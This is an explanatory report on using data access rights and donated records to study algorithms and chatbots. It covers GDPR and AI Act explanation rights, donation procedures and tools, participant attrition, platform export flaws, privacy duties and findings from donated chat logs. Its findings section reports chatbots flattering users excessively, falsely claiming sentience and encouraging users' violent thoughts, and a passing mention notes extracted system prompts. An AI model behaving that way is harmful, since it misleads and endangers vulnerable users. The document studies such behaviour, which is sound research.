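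### From one explanation to a pattern

The main objection to relying on explanations is that one person's explanation can't reveal bias across a population. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that her postcode lowered her score. This may be true even if the lender is refusing far more people from one ethnic group because they live in the same few postcodes. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare refusal rates for otherwise similar applicants from different groups. That requires records on many people, including those the lender accepted.

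People can pool what they receive, though, to learn things that no single reply contains. Suppose forty drivers shared their cancellation ratios, and Uber had flagged everyone above 30% and nobody below 25%. If the rule depended on the ratio alone, the secret limit would have to lie between those two figures. Fraudsters could work this out too, so Uber's worry has some basis. The drivers' union had something like this pooling in mind from the start. Fortune (2020) describes its plan for a "data trust", a store of drivers' data outside the companies' control that would help with collective bargaining. Pooling is much easier with machine-readable files, so it helped that the appeal court rejected Uber's and Ola's use of PDFs for data that drivers had a right to take elsewhere.

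A small study of food couriers in western Switzerland, where there is a similar right of access, shows how much a few requests can reveal. A sociologist who had worked as a bike courier for six months told ten couriers that they could ask for their data. Six asked, and four received their data and agreed to share it. Their files, which came from two delivery platforms, contained a profile with personal details and performance figures, and a log that recorded the time and location whenever a courier was on the way, at a restaurant or idle.

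The couriers had been trying to work out the rules in group chats with more than 10,000 messages. Some thought the system favoured couriers close to the restaurant, while others put more effort into customer ratings or took risks on the road to save time. The files didn't show who was right, because they contained the data each platform recorded but not how it used them. The profile included the courier's language, for instance, but nobody could tell whether this affected who got the next order.

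The files still helped show what information the platforms had. Much of the log came from couriers tapping a button on their phones, and some had been tapping "arrived at restaurant" while still at the corner to improve their average times. The researcher argued that platforms were making important decisions with surprisingly little information, unless they had left some of it out of the replies. They may have done so, since early replies from Uber Eats lacked some data that appeared in later ones.

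Four files are far too few to measure bias, and the study didn't try to. The requests were more useful for organising. The local trade union had focused on employment status and at first dismissed a digital rights group that wanted to talk about data. It later changed its mind, and in September 2022 their alliance led to a motion in parliament for platform workers to have a right of access to data.

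OpenSCHUFA was a much larger attempt to study the score that OQ was trying to understand. In 2018 AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany asked people to request their SCHUFA credit reports and donate them for analysis. Data journalists at Der Spiegel and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed more than 2,000 reports. They found people whom SCHUFA rated as a higher risk even though it had no negative information about them, such as an unpaid debt. They also found that different versions of the score could give the same person noticeably different ratings.

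No single applicant could have shown that either of these was a pattern. One person with a clean record and a poor score might suspect a mistake in their file, but many such cases suggest that the scoring method itself produces these results. However, the project didn't recover SCHUFA's formula, and it couldn't show how common these cases were because its volunteers weren't a representative sample of Germans.

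Pooled requests can therefore partly answer the objection. They work best for finding out what a system records or showing that it treats similar people differently. Measuring discrimination is harder because researchers also need to know, for example, each volunteer's ethnicity, which the company may not hold, and they need volunteers who got a favourable decision. If only refused applicants take part, researchers cannot calculate a refusal rate.

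### When a recommendation counts as a decision

A recommender system rarely refuses anyone outright, but it can rank items where few people will look. If the items are job applicants, a low ranking can matter as much as a refusal. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, the EU's data protection authorities say that "it cannot be excluded" that showing someone specific content through a recommender system is a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, especially where this can have serious consequences for people.

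*EDPB guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, discusses a system that shortlists and ranks job candidates, which could deprive someone of an interview and perhaps the job. Meta objected that the draft guidelines misapplied Article 22 to "ordinary recommender system operations". This is a fair point about most of what a social media feed does, since placing one holiday video above another has no serious effect on anyone. But the regulators' cautious wording leaves room to exclude such cases. The guidelines are also only the regulators' reading of the law, and the CJEU could disagree.

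If a ranking does qualify, an access request could demand the kind of explanation that CK was owed. A candidate whom a job site ranked eightieth could ask:

- which of her data the system used, including anything it inferred about her;
- which factors did most to lower her position;
- whether she would have ranked higher with a different age or postcode, or without a gap in her employment history.

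Asking about an automated decision is harder with social media, because a feed involves thousands of small choices and it isn't clear which of them is the decision. A teenager whose feed fills up with videos about extreme dieting could reasonably argue that the effect is serious, and could ask which searches, viewing times or inferred interests led to those videos. The request should probably name a period and a type of content. Even then, the platform may reply that the user watched similar videos before, which is likely to be true but not very informative.

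Users can still request the personal data behind their recommendations when Article 22 doesn't apply. In *Practical AI Transparency*, Pop Stefanija and Pierson (2020) used transparency and regulatory tools to study the "algorithmic identities" that platforms build for personalisation, advertising and recommendation. A list of inferred interests is useful to a user, especially if it is wrong, but it doesn't show how much each interest affects their recommendations.

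### When a person makes the final decision

Many decisions fall outside Article 22 because a human really does review them, even if they rely heavily on an algorithm. Whether Article 15(1)(h) can still apply to them is disputed. It requires companies to disclose automated decision-making and explain the logic "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers, which could mean that it sometimes covers other cases too. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this broader reading. Metikoš criticises the court for doing so and points to a 2020 ruling in which the Austrian data protection authority granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated.

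Article 86 of the EU's AI Act should help with some of these cases. It lets a person ask for an explanation of a decision that an organisation made based on output from a high-risk AI system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system, such as a bank, receives the request and must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include most credit scoring, recruitment and worker management. The right applies even if a human signs off on the decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation.

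Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which an amendment postponed. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit, recruitment and worker management, so people probably can't rely on Article 86 until then. In the meantime, if a bank says an employee made the decision, the applicant can argue that the employee's review was only symbolic, as the Uber drivers did, or ask the credit agency to explain its score.

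## Collecting donated records from many users

A data donation study pools people's records as OpenSCHUFA did, but with a fixed research question, a consent procedure and some record of who took part. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether ChatGPT tells people with worrying symptoms to see a doctor. She needs real conversations from several hundred people, and some of those conversations will contain things the participants haven't told their families.

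### The procedure

1. Define the question, and work out the least data that could answer it. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, recommend collecting the least intrusive form of the data that is still adequate. The times of messages would be enough to study whether people use ChatGPT at night, but the question about symptoms needs the text.
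2. Recruit participants and check that they have suitable records. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, people needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.
3. Guide them through the export, and remind them to download the file before the link expires. In a study of 15 students at Utrecht University, a research assistant sat with the participants while they did this. According to de Schipper, a research engineer at the University of Amsterdam, it took each student between 30 minutes and an hour.
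4. Filter the export on the participant's own device. A script in the web browser opens the file, keeps only the records the study needs and removes details such as email addresses, so the researcher never receives the rest.
5. Show participants what is left, let them delete parts of it, and only then ask for consent to donate it.
6. Upload the approved records over an encrypted connection.
7. Add a survey to collect what the log lacks, such as the participant's age and whether they did go to a doctor.
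8. Store the records securely under a code instead of a name, set a date for deleting them, and tell participants how to withdraw.

The order of steps 4 to 6 matters because people usually agree to take part before they have seen their export, and few remember what they typed two years ago. In *Me Among Us* (2026), students explored their own calendar data before deciding whether to donate it, and 37.5% then declined. Some might have declined anyway, but a study that asks for consent only at the start gives people no chance to change their minds after seeing their data.

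Nobody can review a long chat history properly, and donors to *Bowling with ChatGPT* averaged about 460 conversations each. A search box helps because participants can look for their employer's or partner's name. But *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, a German panel study, cites interviews in which people liked being able to delete records but didn't always know what to look for or notice the option. Researchers can also let people set conditions on the whole donation. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026) tested a dashboard on which Swiss chatbot users chose how much data to share, for what purpose, and where and for how long the researchers would store it.

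A participant's right to withdraw can conflict with anonymity. The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) stated that participants could withdraw at any time, but that the researchers couldn't delete a donated ChatGPT history on request because they kept no link between the person and the data. That protects participants if the data leaks, but someone who regrets donating can't have their data deleted. A random code that only the participant keeps would solve most of this problem, since they could quote it to have their records deleted.

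### Tools

Researchers don't need to build this from scratch. Zhao and colleagues compare five existing open-source tools with their own system, CANDOR.

| Tool | Records it handles | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Port | Exports from many services | Extracts the chosen records in the participant's browser and shows them before upload. A companion platform, Next, adds storage and surveys |
| Data Donation Module (DDM) | Exports from many services | Filters records in the browser by rules the researcher sets, and has a built-in questionnaire and encrypted storage |
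| OSD2F | Exports from many services | Lets participants inspect the records and deselect single items. The host institution handles most of the security |
| Dona | WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram messages | Removes the text in the browser and donates only data such as the time and length of each message |
| ChatDashboard | WhatsApp chats | Lets participants upload, review and donate chats, and includes software to anonymise them |
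| CANDOR | Search, video and music histories, among others | Lets participants choose services, types of data and dates, then removes identifying details on a protected server after upload |

Port is probably the best starting point for a chatbot study, because the Utrecht team has already used it for ChatGPT. It showed the students their conversations in a searchable table, and the researchers received nothing from a student until they clicked a button to share them. CANDOR is designed to study the content of videos and searches, which needs heavier processing than a browser can easily do, so participants have to trust the university with the raw file. Its designers promise to release the code once a journal accepts their paper.

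### How much to ask for, and from whom

A full history lets a researcher see how a chatbot's behaviour changed over several years, but asking for one can lead more participants to drop out. *How Much Data Should I Request* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned Facebook and Instagram users to request either one year of data or all of it. Those who requested all of it were less likely to finish. The researchers think the main reason was delay rather than privacy concerns, since platforms take longer to deliver large files and people lose interest while they wait.

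A ChatGPT export normally contains the whole history, so the researcher has to filter it on the participant's device. For the question about symptoms, the script could extract only conversations that mention an illness or a body part, plus a count of all the others. Participants would then not have to donate the text of unrelated conversations. The script would also miss people who describe their symptoms in slang or misspell them, so the researcher should first test the word list on a few full histories.

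Letting participants delete records also has a drawback. The German panel study found that deletions made the data significantly less complete for people who used the option, though these were mostly first-time donors. If participants delete the embarrassing chats, our researcher will lose many of the symptoms she wanted to study. She should still offer the option, and have the script record how many conversations each person removed.

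The cheapest way to recruit donors is through a crowdwork panel such as Prolific, whose members do small online tasks for money. Recruitment is fast, and researchers can filter for people who use ChatGPT, but panel members are unusually comfortable with computers and with sharing data for payment. *Bowling with ChatGPT* recruited this way. Of its 300 donors, 61% were men and only four were 65 or older. Half lived in the United States, where people can't normally rely on the GDPR, so the method worked there only because OpenAI offers its export button to Americans too.

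The alternative is a probability sample, which draws people at random from a list such as a population register, so that everyone on it has a known chance of selection. This costs much more, and most of the people it selects may still refuse to donate. In the German panel study, 12.8% of 2,318 eligible people donated data from at least one of four social media platforms, although the study used a commercial panel with quotas for age, gender and education instead of a random draw. About two thirds of the donors didn't donate again six months later.

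A crowdwork panel is enough to show that ChatGPT sometimes fails to recommend a doctor. A probability sample is worth the money for estimating how often this happens across a country, provided that people who refuse to donate their records at least answer a short survey. The researcher can use the answers to check whether they are, for example, older or in worse health than the donors.

Payments to participants vary. The German study offered €5 for the first platform and €3 for each additional one, while the Utrecht students got a €15 gift card. *Bowling with ChatGPT* paid $5 for conversations, $3 for uploaded and generated files, $1 each for shared conversations and ratings, and $2 for a survey. Paying by the file is fair in one sense, because each file is worth something to the researcher, but it also gives people who need the money a reason to hand over files they would rather keep private.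 It seems better to pay participants a flat amount for their time, however much they delete.

### Letting researchers file the requests

*Amplifying Privacy* (Asghari, van Biemen and Warnier, 2021) describes a method in which participants delegate their right of access to researchers, who make the requests for them. The GDPR neither mentions nor forbids delegating access requests, and national laws generally let people appoint a representative. In the Netherlands, where the researchers tried the method, a declaration signed by both parties was enough. Other countries may require different proof.

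The researcher first meets each participant, who lists organisations that probably hold their data and decides for each one whether to delegate the request. The participant signs a form and provides a copy of their identity document. The researcher then sends a standard letter and handles the replies through a mailbox that the participant can also read. The participant can take over or stop the correspondence at any point.

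In the pilot, from June to October 2018, one researcher contacted 116 organisations on behalf of ten people recruited from among his family, friends and their friends. Of the organisations, 81% replied, about the same as in earlier studies without delegation, and 51% replied on time and adequately. Each request took the researcher about an hour and a half and the participant 20 minutes. Participants in two earlier studies, who did more of the work, spent between an hour and an hour and a half per request.

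Many organisations disputed whether participants could legally delegate their requests, and the researcher had to cite the Dutch Civil Code in reply. Some asked for further proof of identity. A few contacted participants directly and pleaded with them to withdraw their requests. Most people would find this awkward, especially from an organisation they know personally, such as their dentist, so researchers need to warn participants that it may happen.

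Delegating requests to a researcher makes little sense for plain chat histories. At the pilot's pace, 300 requests would take a researcher 450 hours, whereas each participant could use the export button in a minute. OpenAI may also want proof that the requester controls the account, which only the participant can give. Delegation is more useful for records that the export probably leaves out, such as safety flags and estimated ages. These require a written request and often an argument, which a researcher who has made it many times will handle better than a first-time participant.

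### From 4,600 people to 408

Most people who enter a donation study never end up in the data, whoever files the requests. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report their loss of participants in detail in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. To find out how often Prolific members use ChatGPT to answer surveys, they compared the times of people's chats with the times when they were doing surveys. This required two donations, a ChatGPT history in the winter of 2026 and a record of Prolific tasks that summer.

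| Stage | People left | Who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Answered both eligibility questions | 4,600 | |
| Used ChatGPT at least once a week | 2,985 | Occasional users |
| Had also had an account for at least a month | 2,884 | New users |
| Completed the first study and donated a ChatGPT history | 767 | People who were unwilling or unable to finish |
| Donated their Prolific records | 425 | People who didn't accept the second invitation |
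| Had at least one usable task | 408 | People with no suitable task in the period their chats covered |

The 4,600 were already an unusual group. They lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, had completed more than ten Prolific studies and had told Prolific they used ChatGPT.

The researchers deliberately excluded occasional users, which makes sense for studying a habit but would be a bad choice for our question about symptoms. Our study would need someone who opens ChatGPT twice a year, both times because of chest pain. Excluding new users removed only 101 people, but a study of how beginners treat a chatbot's advice would need them.

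The most worrying loss by far came next, when only 767 of the 2,884 eligible people (about 27%) donated a history. Sehgal and colleagues don't compare the other 2,117 with the donors, so readers can't tell how the two groups differed. Some may have given up on the export, which would tilt the sample towards people who are good with computers. Others may have wanted to keep something private. If people with serious health worries were more likely to refuse, the donated chats would contain too few serious symptoms, and collecting more donations in the same way wouldn't fix that.

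A donation rate of about 27% isn't unusual. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Keusch and others of more than 900 German Facebook users, in which about 80% said they were willing to donate but only a third of those managed to, or about 27% of the sample. In OpenSCHUFA, volunteers completed and shared only 4,000 of 30,000 requests, according to Asghari and colleagues.

Reassuringly, the 425 people who took part in the second donation and the 342 who didn't had used ChatGPT about equally, with a median of roughly one conversation every four days in both groups. Their ages, genders and countries were also similar. But all 767 had already been willing to give strangers their chat history, so the comparison is very weak evidence about the people who refused the first time.

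People who often cheat on surveys have a good reason not to donate the evidence. The researchers had collected the chats for an unrelated study, and their later invitation didn't tell people that they had been chosen because they had donated chats. The new consent form said only that the researchers might "connect your responses to prior research records". This probably helped the study by keeping some cheaters in the sample, but participants may not have realised that the researchers would use their chats to check whether they had used AI on paid surveys. An ethics board approved the study, but the wording seems too vague for a use that many participants would have wanted to know about.

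### How platforms get in the way

Some people drop out because the export is late, confusing or broken. *Fulfilling data access obligations* (Hase, Ausloos and colleagues, 2024) identifies 14 obstacles from the experiences of twelve donation projects that ran between 2018 and 2024. Users often had to request their data in a web browser even if they only used the app. They couldn't tell when the file would arrive, and on Facebook and Instagram it expired after four days. During one project, Google changed its file formats without warning and didn't answer when the researchers asked for help.

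All twelve projects also had trouble telling whether an export was complete. Exports rarely showed whether a user had found a video through a recommendation or a friend, information that is essential for studying a recommender system. Some records were wrong, such as one person's Google data, according to which they had travelled 200 km on foot in half an hour.

Hase and colleagues say that platforms should do four things:

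- provide one permanent link for requesting data, with files that users can download for at least 30 days;
- publish documentation of what each record means, and announce changes at least 30 days ahead;
- include everything they hold on a user's activity, along with its context;
- let users authorise a researcher to receive chosen data directly from the platform, which would make delegation a standard feature.

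Platforms have made some progress on the first of these. When Hase and colleagues checked six platforms in May 2024, most had begun to accept requests through the app, and TikTok had started to notify users when their file was ready. Pöhn and Gruschka found the request process satisfactory at nearly all the services they tested.

Newer evidence on whether platforms' data exports are complete and easy to interpret is mostly discouraging. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, had automated accounts watch videos on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube in late 2024 and compared their own logs with the exports. TikTok's export contained everything the accounts had watched and YouTube's contained 99.5%, but Instagram's left out every video from its reels feed. None of the three platforms included a guide to the files. TikTok also gave some real users about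 180 days of viewing history and others about 455, even though all of them had used it for at least 450 days. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that the second group watched far more videos.

Platforms still disrupt studies by changing their exports. Facebook did this in early 2025 while the German panel study was collecting data, and the study's script could no longer read an unknown number of donations. In *A New Research Report*, Oates (2026) tested the export tools of eight platforms and concluded that most were designed to satisfy regulators rather than to preserve people's data. None of these studies mentions a platform that lets users send data directly to researchers, which is the fourth recommendation.

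There is less evidence about chatbots, and a recent change makes their memory harder to study. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which used histories from February 2026, both relied on the memory entries in donated exports. Zaman and Hoque report that by September OpenAI had replaced the default list of entries with a summary and that, as far as they could tell, exports no longer contained the entries. Researchers starting a similar study now may have to request the entries in writing.

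### Privacy for donors and for the people they mention

Once donated records arrive, the researcher's institution becomes a controller with its own duties under the GDPR. It needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as the donor's consent or, for a public university, a task in the public interest. Article 9 gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and sex life, all of which turn up in chat histories. To use such data, the institution also needs an exception, such as the donor's explicit consent or a law that permits the research with safeguards. A form that satisfies an ethics board may not meet these requirements, so the researcher should involve the university's data protection officer before recruiting anyone.

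Donors can't consent for other people who appear in their data. A user might paste in her sister's messages and ask ChatGPT whether the sister sounds depressed. If she donates that conversation, the researcher receives an assessment of the mental health of someone who has never heard of the study. The researcher needs a separate legal basis for the sister's data, probably public interest or legitimate interests, and an Article 9 exception that doesn't depend on the donor's consent. Article 14 normally also requires the researcher to inform the sister, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The researcher is probably exempt from informing her if she appears only as "my sister", since tracing her would mean collecting more data about her. The best protection is to remove such passages before upload if the study doesn't need them.

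Software can remove many names from donated chats, but a chat that mentions a job, a village and a rare illness may still identify someone. Zhao and colleagues warn that no automated method catches all such details, so researchers should treat donated chats as personal data even after cleaning them.

Zaman and Hoque's health study, from September 2026, shows how much sensitive material can remain. They used ChatGPT histories from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, whom a research team had recruited through the crowdwork site Clickworker. The team automatically removed names, places and phone numbers, but only after the full files had been uploaded. Zaman and Hoque excluded people with very few messages, which left 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users.

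The researchers gave the users' side of each conversation to Llama 3.3 70B, an AI model from Meta that they could run on their own computers. It put each conversation into one of seven categories of health information and scored the privacy risk from 1 to 5. It classified about 21% of conversations as containing personal health information and scored 3.6% at 4 or 5, for example because they named a clinic or mentioned HIV. It also flagged direct identifiers, such as patient numbers or full names linked to an illness, in 632 conversations. Either the automatic cleaning had missed these identifiers or the model had flagged them by mistake.

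To check the model, the two authors reviewed 200 of its answers and judged 188 of them (94%) correct. This result is less impressive than it sounds because they could see the model's labels and explanations as they judged, which makes it easy to agree with the model. They also drew the 200 cases from across the health categories, so the check may be a poor measure of how much health information the model overlooked.

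More importantly, the 94% measures whether the model described the text correctly, and nobody checked whether the users really had the conditions. The model was instructed to treat any symptom, drug or test result as the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise, so a nursing student who pastes in homework about diabetes could count as a person with diabetes. The 21% is also broad, since about two thirds of it is low-risk material, such as a user's diet, or their age in a question about exercise. The study is good evidence that donated chats contain a lot of apparent health information, but much weaker evidence about any one person's health.

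Wrong guesses can still hurt people if the data leaks, since an employer who saw the label "diabetes" wouldn't know that the person had asked about it for homework. This is a good reason to restrict who can see donated chats, including companies whose AI models label them. Zaman and Hoque ran their model offline because the data was so sensitive. Sehgal and colleagues sent the chats that overlapped with surveys to an OpenAI model. OpenAI presumably already had those chats, but a donor who had since deleted them from their account might object to OpenAI receiving them again. The consent form should name any outside company that will process the data.

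Other researchers can't easily check the results without seeing the chats. *Bowling with ChatGPT* has published code, but the donated histories aren't shared and will be deleted within three years of the project's end. Zhao and colleagues also favour publishing the software and documentation while keeping the data closed, perhaps with controlled access for other researchers where the consent form allows it. This seems right for chat histories, though outsiders then usually have to trust the original team's labels or collect their own donations.

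Participants may also worry about what their own institution could do with the data. Some of the Utrecht students' chats might have shown that they had cheated on essays, so the university signed a document promising never to make the researchers hand over the data for fraud or plagiarism cases. A university's promise doesn't bind a court, so a researcher who collects chats about drug use or immigration status should find out what the authorities could demand before telling participants that their records are confidential.

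## What donated records have shown and how far they can be trusted

The main donation studies of chatbots have examined broader questions than whether ChatGPT tells people with worrying symptoms to see a doctor, which they haven't covered. Their findings describe both the system, such as how often a chatbot searches the web before it replies, and its users, such as how often people ask about their health. The two are easy to confuse because what a chatbot does in a log depends partly on what people typed.

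### What the chatbots did

The 300 donors to *Bowling with ChatGPT* supplied about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. These contained 825,000 turns, each made up of a user message and the reply. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the turns. It classified 47.1% of ChatGPT's messages as presenting ChatGPT in a human-like way. That share rose from 30% to around 60% over the period, mostly after mid-2024, while the share of turns in which users treated ChatGPT as human stayed between 20% and 30%. The change therefore probably came from the product rather than its users.

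The 47.1% figure is harder to interpret. About two thirds of the flagged messages contained "personhood claims", a category that includes first-person pronouns, so "I can help with that" might count. The trend is more informative than the level, as long as GPT-4o labelled old and new messages in the same way.

ChatGPT also seems to have suggested next steps more often, such as offering to turn an answer into an email. Users followed at least one suggestion in about 11% of conversations before GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and in almost 50% afterwards. Longer conversations could explain some of that rise. If users follow a suggestion in 10% of turns, the chance of at least one is 19% in a two-turn conversation and 47% in a six-turn one. The share of turns in which users followed a suggestion is a fairer measure, and it also rose, so length doesn't explain the whole increase.

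The web search study by Amani and colleagues covered 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Reddit and YouTube were prominent in the search results for ChatGPT and Grok but absent from Claude's. The researchers also split replies into individual claims and checked which web pages supported them. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims matched a page that the search had returned but the reply didn't cite. A user who clicked every link in the reply would not find the source of those claims.

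The donated histories also show how ChatGPT's older memory feature worked. Zaman and Hoque searched the message just before each memory entry for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. They found no such request for over 95% of entries. The search will have missed requests in other languages or unusual wording, but probably not enough to change the result much. The logs don't show whether users minded.

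Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, are harder to study this way. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 553 transcripts that users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to an earlier project. They removed very short chats and role play unconnected to the user's real identity, leaving 145 transcripts (98 from Character.AI and 47 from Replika). They compared these with conversations from a controlled study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

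An AI model sorted the users' messages into five types, such as inner distress or a request for help, and the replies into seven, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers from a system's past behaviour which actions it favours, to estimate how likely each type of reply was after each type of message. Simple percentages predicted the replies almost as well overall, so the results mostly show how often a chatbot gave each type of reply to each type of message.

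When users expressed inner distress, Replika tended to ask follow-up questions, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, and Character.AI had no dominant response. The Character.AI result may not mean much, because the donated transcripts covered 112 different characters and didn't include their settings. The Replika result comes from only 45 users. GPT-4.1's probability of asking a follow-up question about inner distress fell by about 8 percentage points a week, but this finding comes from the controlled study. The donated transcripts can't show whether the same thing happens on Replika or Character.AI.

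Researchers can also recruit people who say an AI system harmed them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, many of them members of a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

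These results are alarming, and they show that chatbots did behave like this with real people over thousands of messages. They can't show how common this behaviour is, because the researchers chose the sample for its bad outcomes. It is also unclear how much the chatbots caused the delusions and how much they went along with delusions people already had.

### What the users did

The largest of these donated collections covers countries that earlier donation studies left out. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Zaman and Hoque used most of the same histories, so the two studies aren't independent. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in every country, and work and coursework each accounted for about a fifth overall. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest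 topic in Pakistan, while health was the largest in India and Brazil. All the donors did paid online tasks and two thirds were men, so some of the differences between countries may reflect who signed up.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that people increasingly used ChatGPT to share feelings, statements or reflections, which they call "expressing". By the end of the period, this was the main label for roughly a fifth of conversations. To check that newcomers weren't driving the trend, they compared the first and last three active months of 449 long-term users. The share of "expressing" conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and rose for 81% of these users.

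The trend is fairly convincing, but the estimated level is unreliable. When one of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand, only 35% of those the model had flagged as "expressing" really were, although the model caught 78% of the true cases. If the model flags 20% of conversations, about 7% of all conversations are correctly flagged. Since those are 78% of the true cases, the real share would be about 9%. This is a rough correction from a small sample, but it shows how much labelling errors can change the estimate. Researchers also can't tell from the logs whether people became more open or ChatGPT began prompting them to reveal more.

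*Bowling with ChatGPT* has similar findings for its mostly American and European donors. Health was the largest topic, at 10.1% of conversations, and people revealed personal data in 35% of conversations. The share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70%.

Some studies try to link a chatbot's behaviour to users' reactions. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates and found that ChatGPT's apologies were the strongest predictor of a student using it more the following week. They suggest that people find it rewarding when a chatbot admits and fixes a mistake. Another possible explanation is that apologies often follow complaints, and students who complain instead of closing the tab are probably already committed users.

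In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) used a much larger sample of more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about health and finance, from a commercial panel that pays people to share their data. They looked for signs that users were struggling, such as repeating a question. When replies were short, users tended to repeat themselves less if the replies had a more varied vocabulary, but this link weakened as replies got longer. The study didn't vary the replies at random, so it doesn't prove that the wording helped. Our researcher could use a similar measure to check whether people asked again after ChatGPT told them to see a doctor.

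### What donated feeds can show

Donated social media histories can show what a recommender system showed real people. Karnam and colleagues cite two TikTok studies from 2024. One examined how users engage with recommended videos, and the other examined how the feed mixes "exploration" (trying out new subjects on a user) with "exploitation" (giving them more of what they already seem to like). A dated list of videos suits questions like these.

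*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) uses donated histories covering 170 to 450 days to study how TikTok's algorithm and its users interact. For most videos, the researchers could infer the viewing time and compare it with the video's length to estimate how much of it people had watched. This is a sensible measure of interest, though it could overstate interest when someone puts down their phone with a video open.

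The donated histories contained 3.9 million different videos, but the researchers had descriptions and content data for only 2.65 million, about two thirds. They excluded videos that had been deleted or were no longer public. This may matter little in a study of people's hobbies, but it could badly distort a study of harmful recommendations. If TikTok removes the worst videos before the researcher looks them up, the feed will seem safer than it was. Creators also delete their own videos, so a missing video doesn't prove that TikTok removed it. Where missing videos could affect the findings, researchers should collect the videos soon after each donation and report how many were already unavailable.

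Exports rarely show how a user came to a video, so researchers also need a comparison to tell what the recommender caused. One option is to use automated accounts that watch the same videos but linger on different ones.

### How the results compare with providers' own studies

AI companies can study all of their users without asking anyone to request a file. OpenAI's main study, from 2025, sampled conversations from a base of roughly 700 million weekly users, according to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. This avoids most of the problem of people refusing to donate, but it raises a question about consent. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study on Microsoft's own data, says in its ethics statement that the terms of use cover research on anonymised records. Many of those users have probably never read the terms.

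OpenAI and the donation studies both find that most ChatGPT use is unrelated to work, and that people mainly want practical guidance, information and help with writing. These findings are not fully independent, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella deliberately sorted their conversations into OpenAI's categories, using OpenAI's published instructions and an OpenAI model. This makes the figures comparable but also carries over any gaps in the categories. When they had software group the conversations without preset categories, it found topics that OpenAI's scheme doesn't separate, such as religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan.

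Where the results differ, there is usually a plain reason.

- Work made up 18.5% of conversations among the Indian donors, compared with 27% in OpenAI's worldwide figures. The donors were young, many were students, and few had office jobs.
- OpenAI counts a message as "expressing" if it is neither a question nor a task, while the four-country study counts only feelings, statements and reflections, with a separate category for leftovers. The two shares don't measure the same thing.
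- Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were for things like emotional support and companionship, according to Moore, Anthis and colleagues. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 14.2% of turns. These are different products, and one figure counts conversations while the other counts turns. The companion label also included a lot of role play.

A provider's study is usually better for estimating how common something is. OpenAI, for example, has published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal intentions, which nobody could work out from 19 people's logs. But outsiders can't re-analyse the conversations behind a provider's figures, and the company decides what to ask and what to publish. Donors can also state their age and gender, whereas OpenAI guessed gender from names in its report on India.

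The two kinds of study would work well together. If OpenAI published its definition of a conversation that shows suicidal intent, outsiders could apply it to donated chats and see how many serious cases it missed.

### What a log leaves out

Even a complete and honest export lacks information that researchers need to explain a chatbot's behaviour.

- System prompts, the hidden instructions that a company gives the model before the user's first message. Amani and colleagues had to rely on versions of OpenAI's prompts that someone had extracted and put online.
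- The exact model version. An export may say "gpt-4o", but a company can update a model without changing the label. Some records lack even that. In one set of conversations from harmed users, 26.4% of the chatbot's messages had no known model.
- Safety-filter decisions. A log may contain a refusal without showing whether the model itself or a separate filter produced it. If a filter flagged a message and nothing visible happened, the conversation looks normal.
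- Deleted chats, which are often the ones a study of harm needs.
- What the system would have said to someone else. A log contains one reply to one person, so it can't show whether a man and a woman with the same chest pain would get the same advice.

Researchers can record some of this if they run the service themselves. WildChat is a collection of conversations from a free chatbot that researchers offered to people who agreed to share their chats. It records which model was used and the moderation result for each conversation. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used 37,845 of these conversations. The moderation results come from WildChat's service, so they don't show what ChatGPT's own filters would have done.

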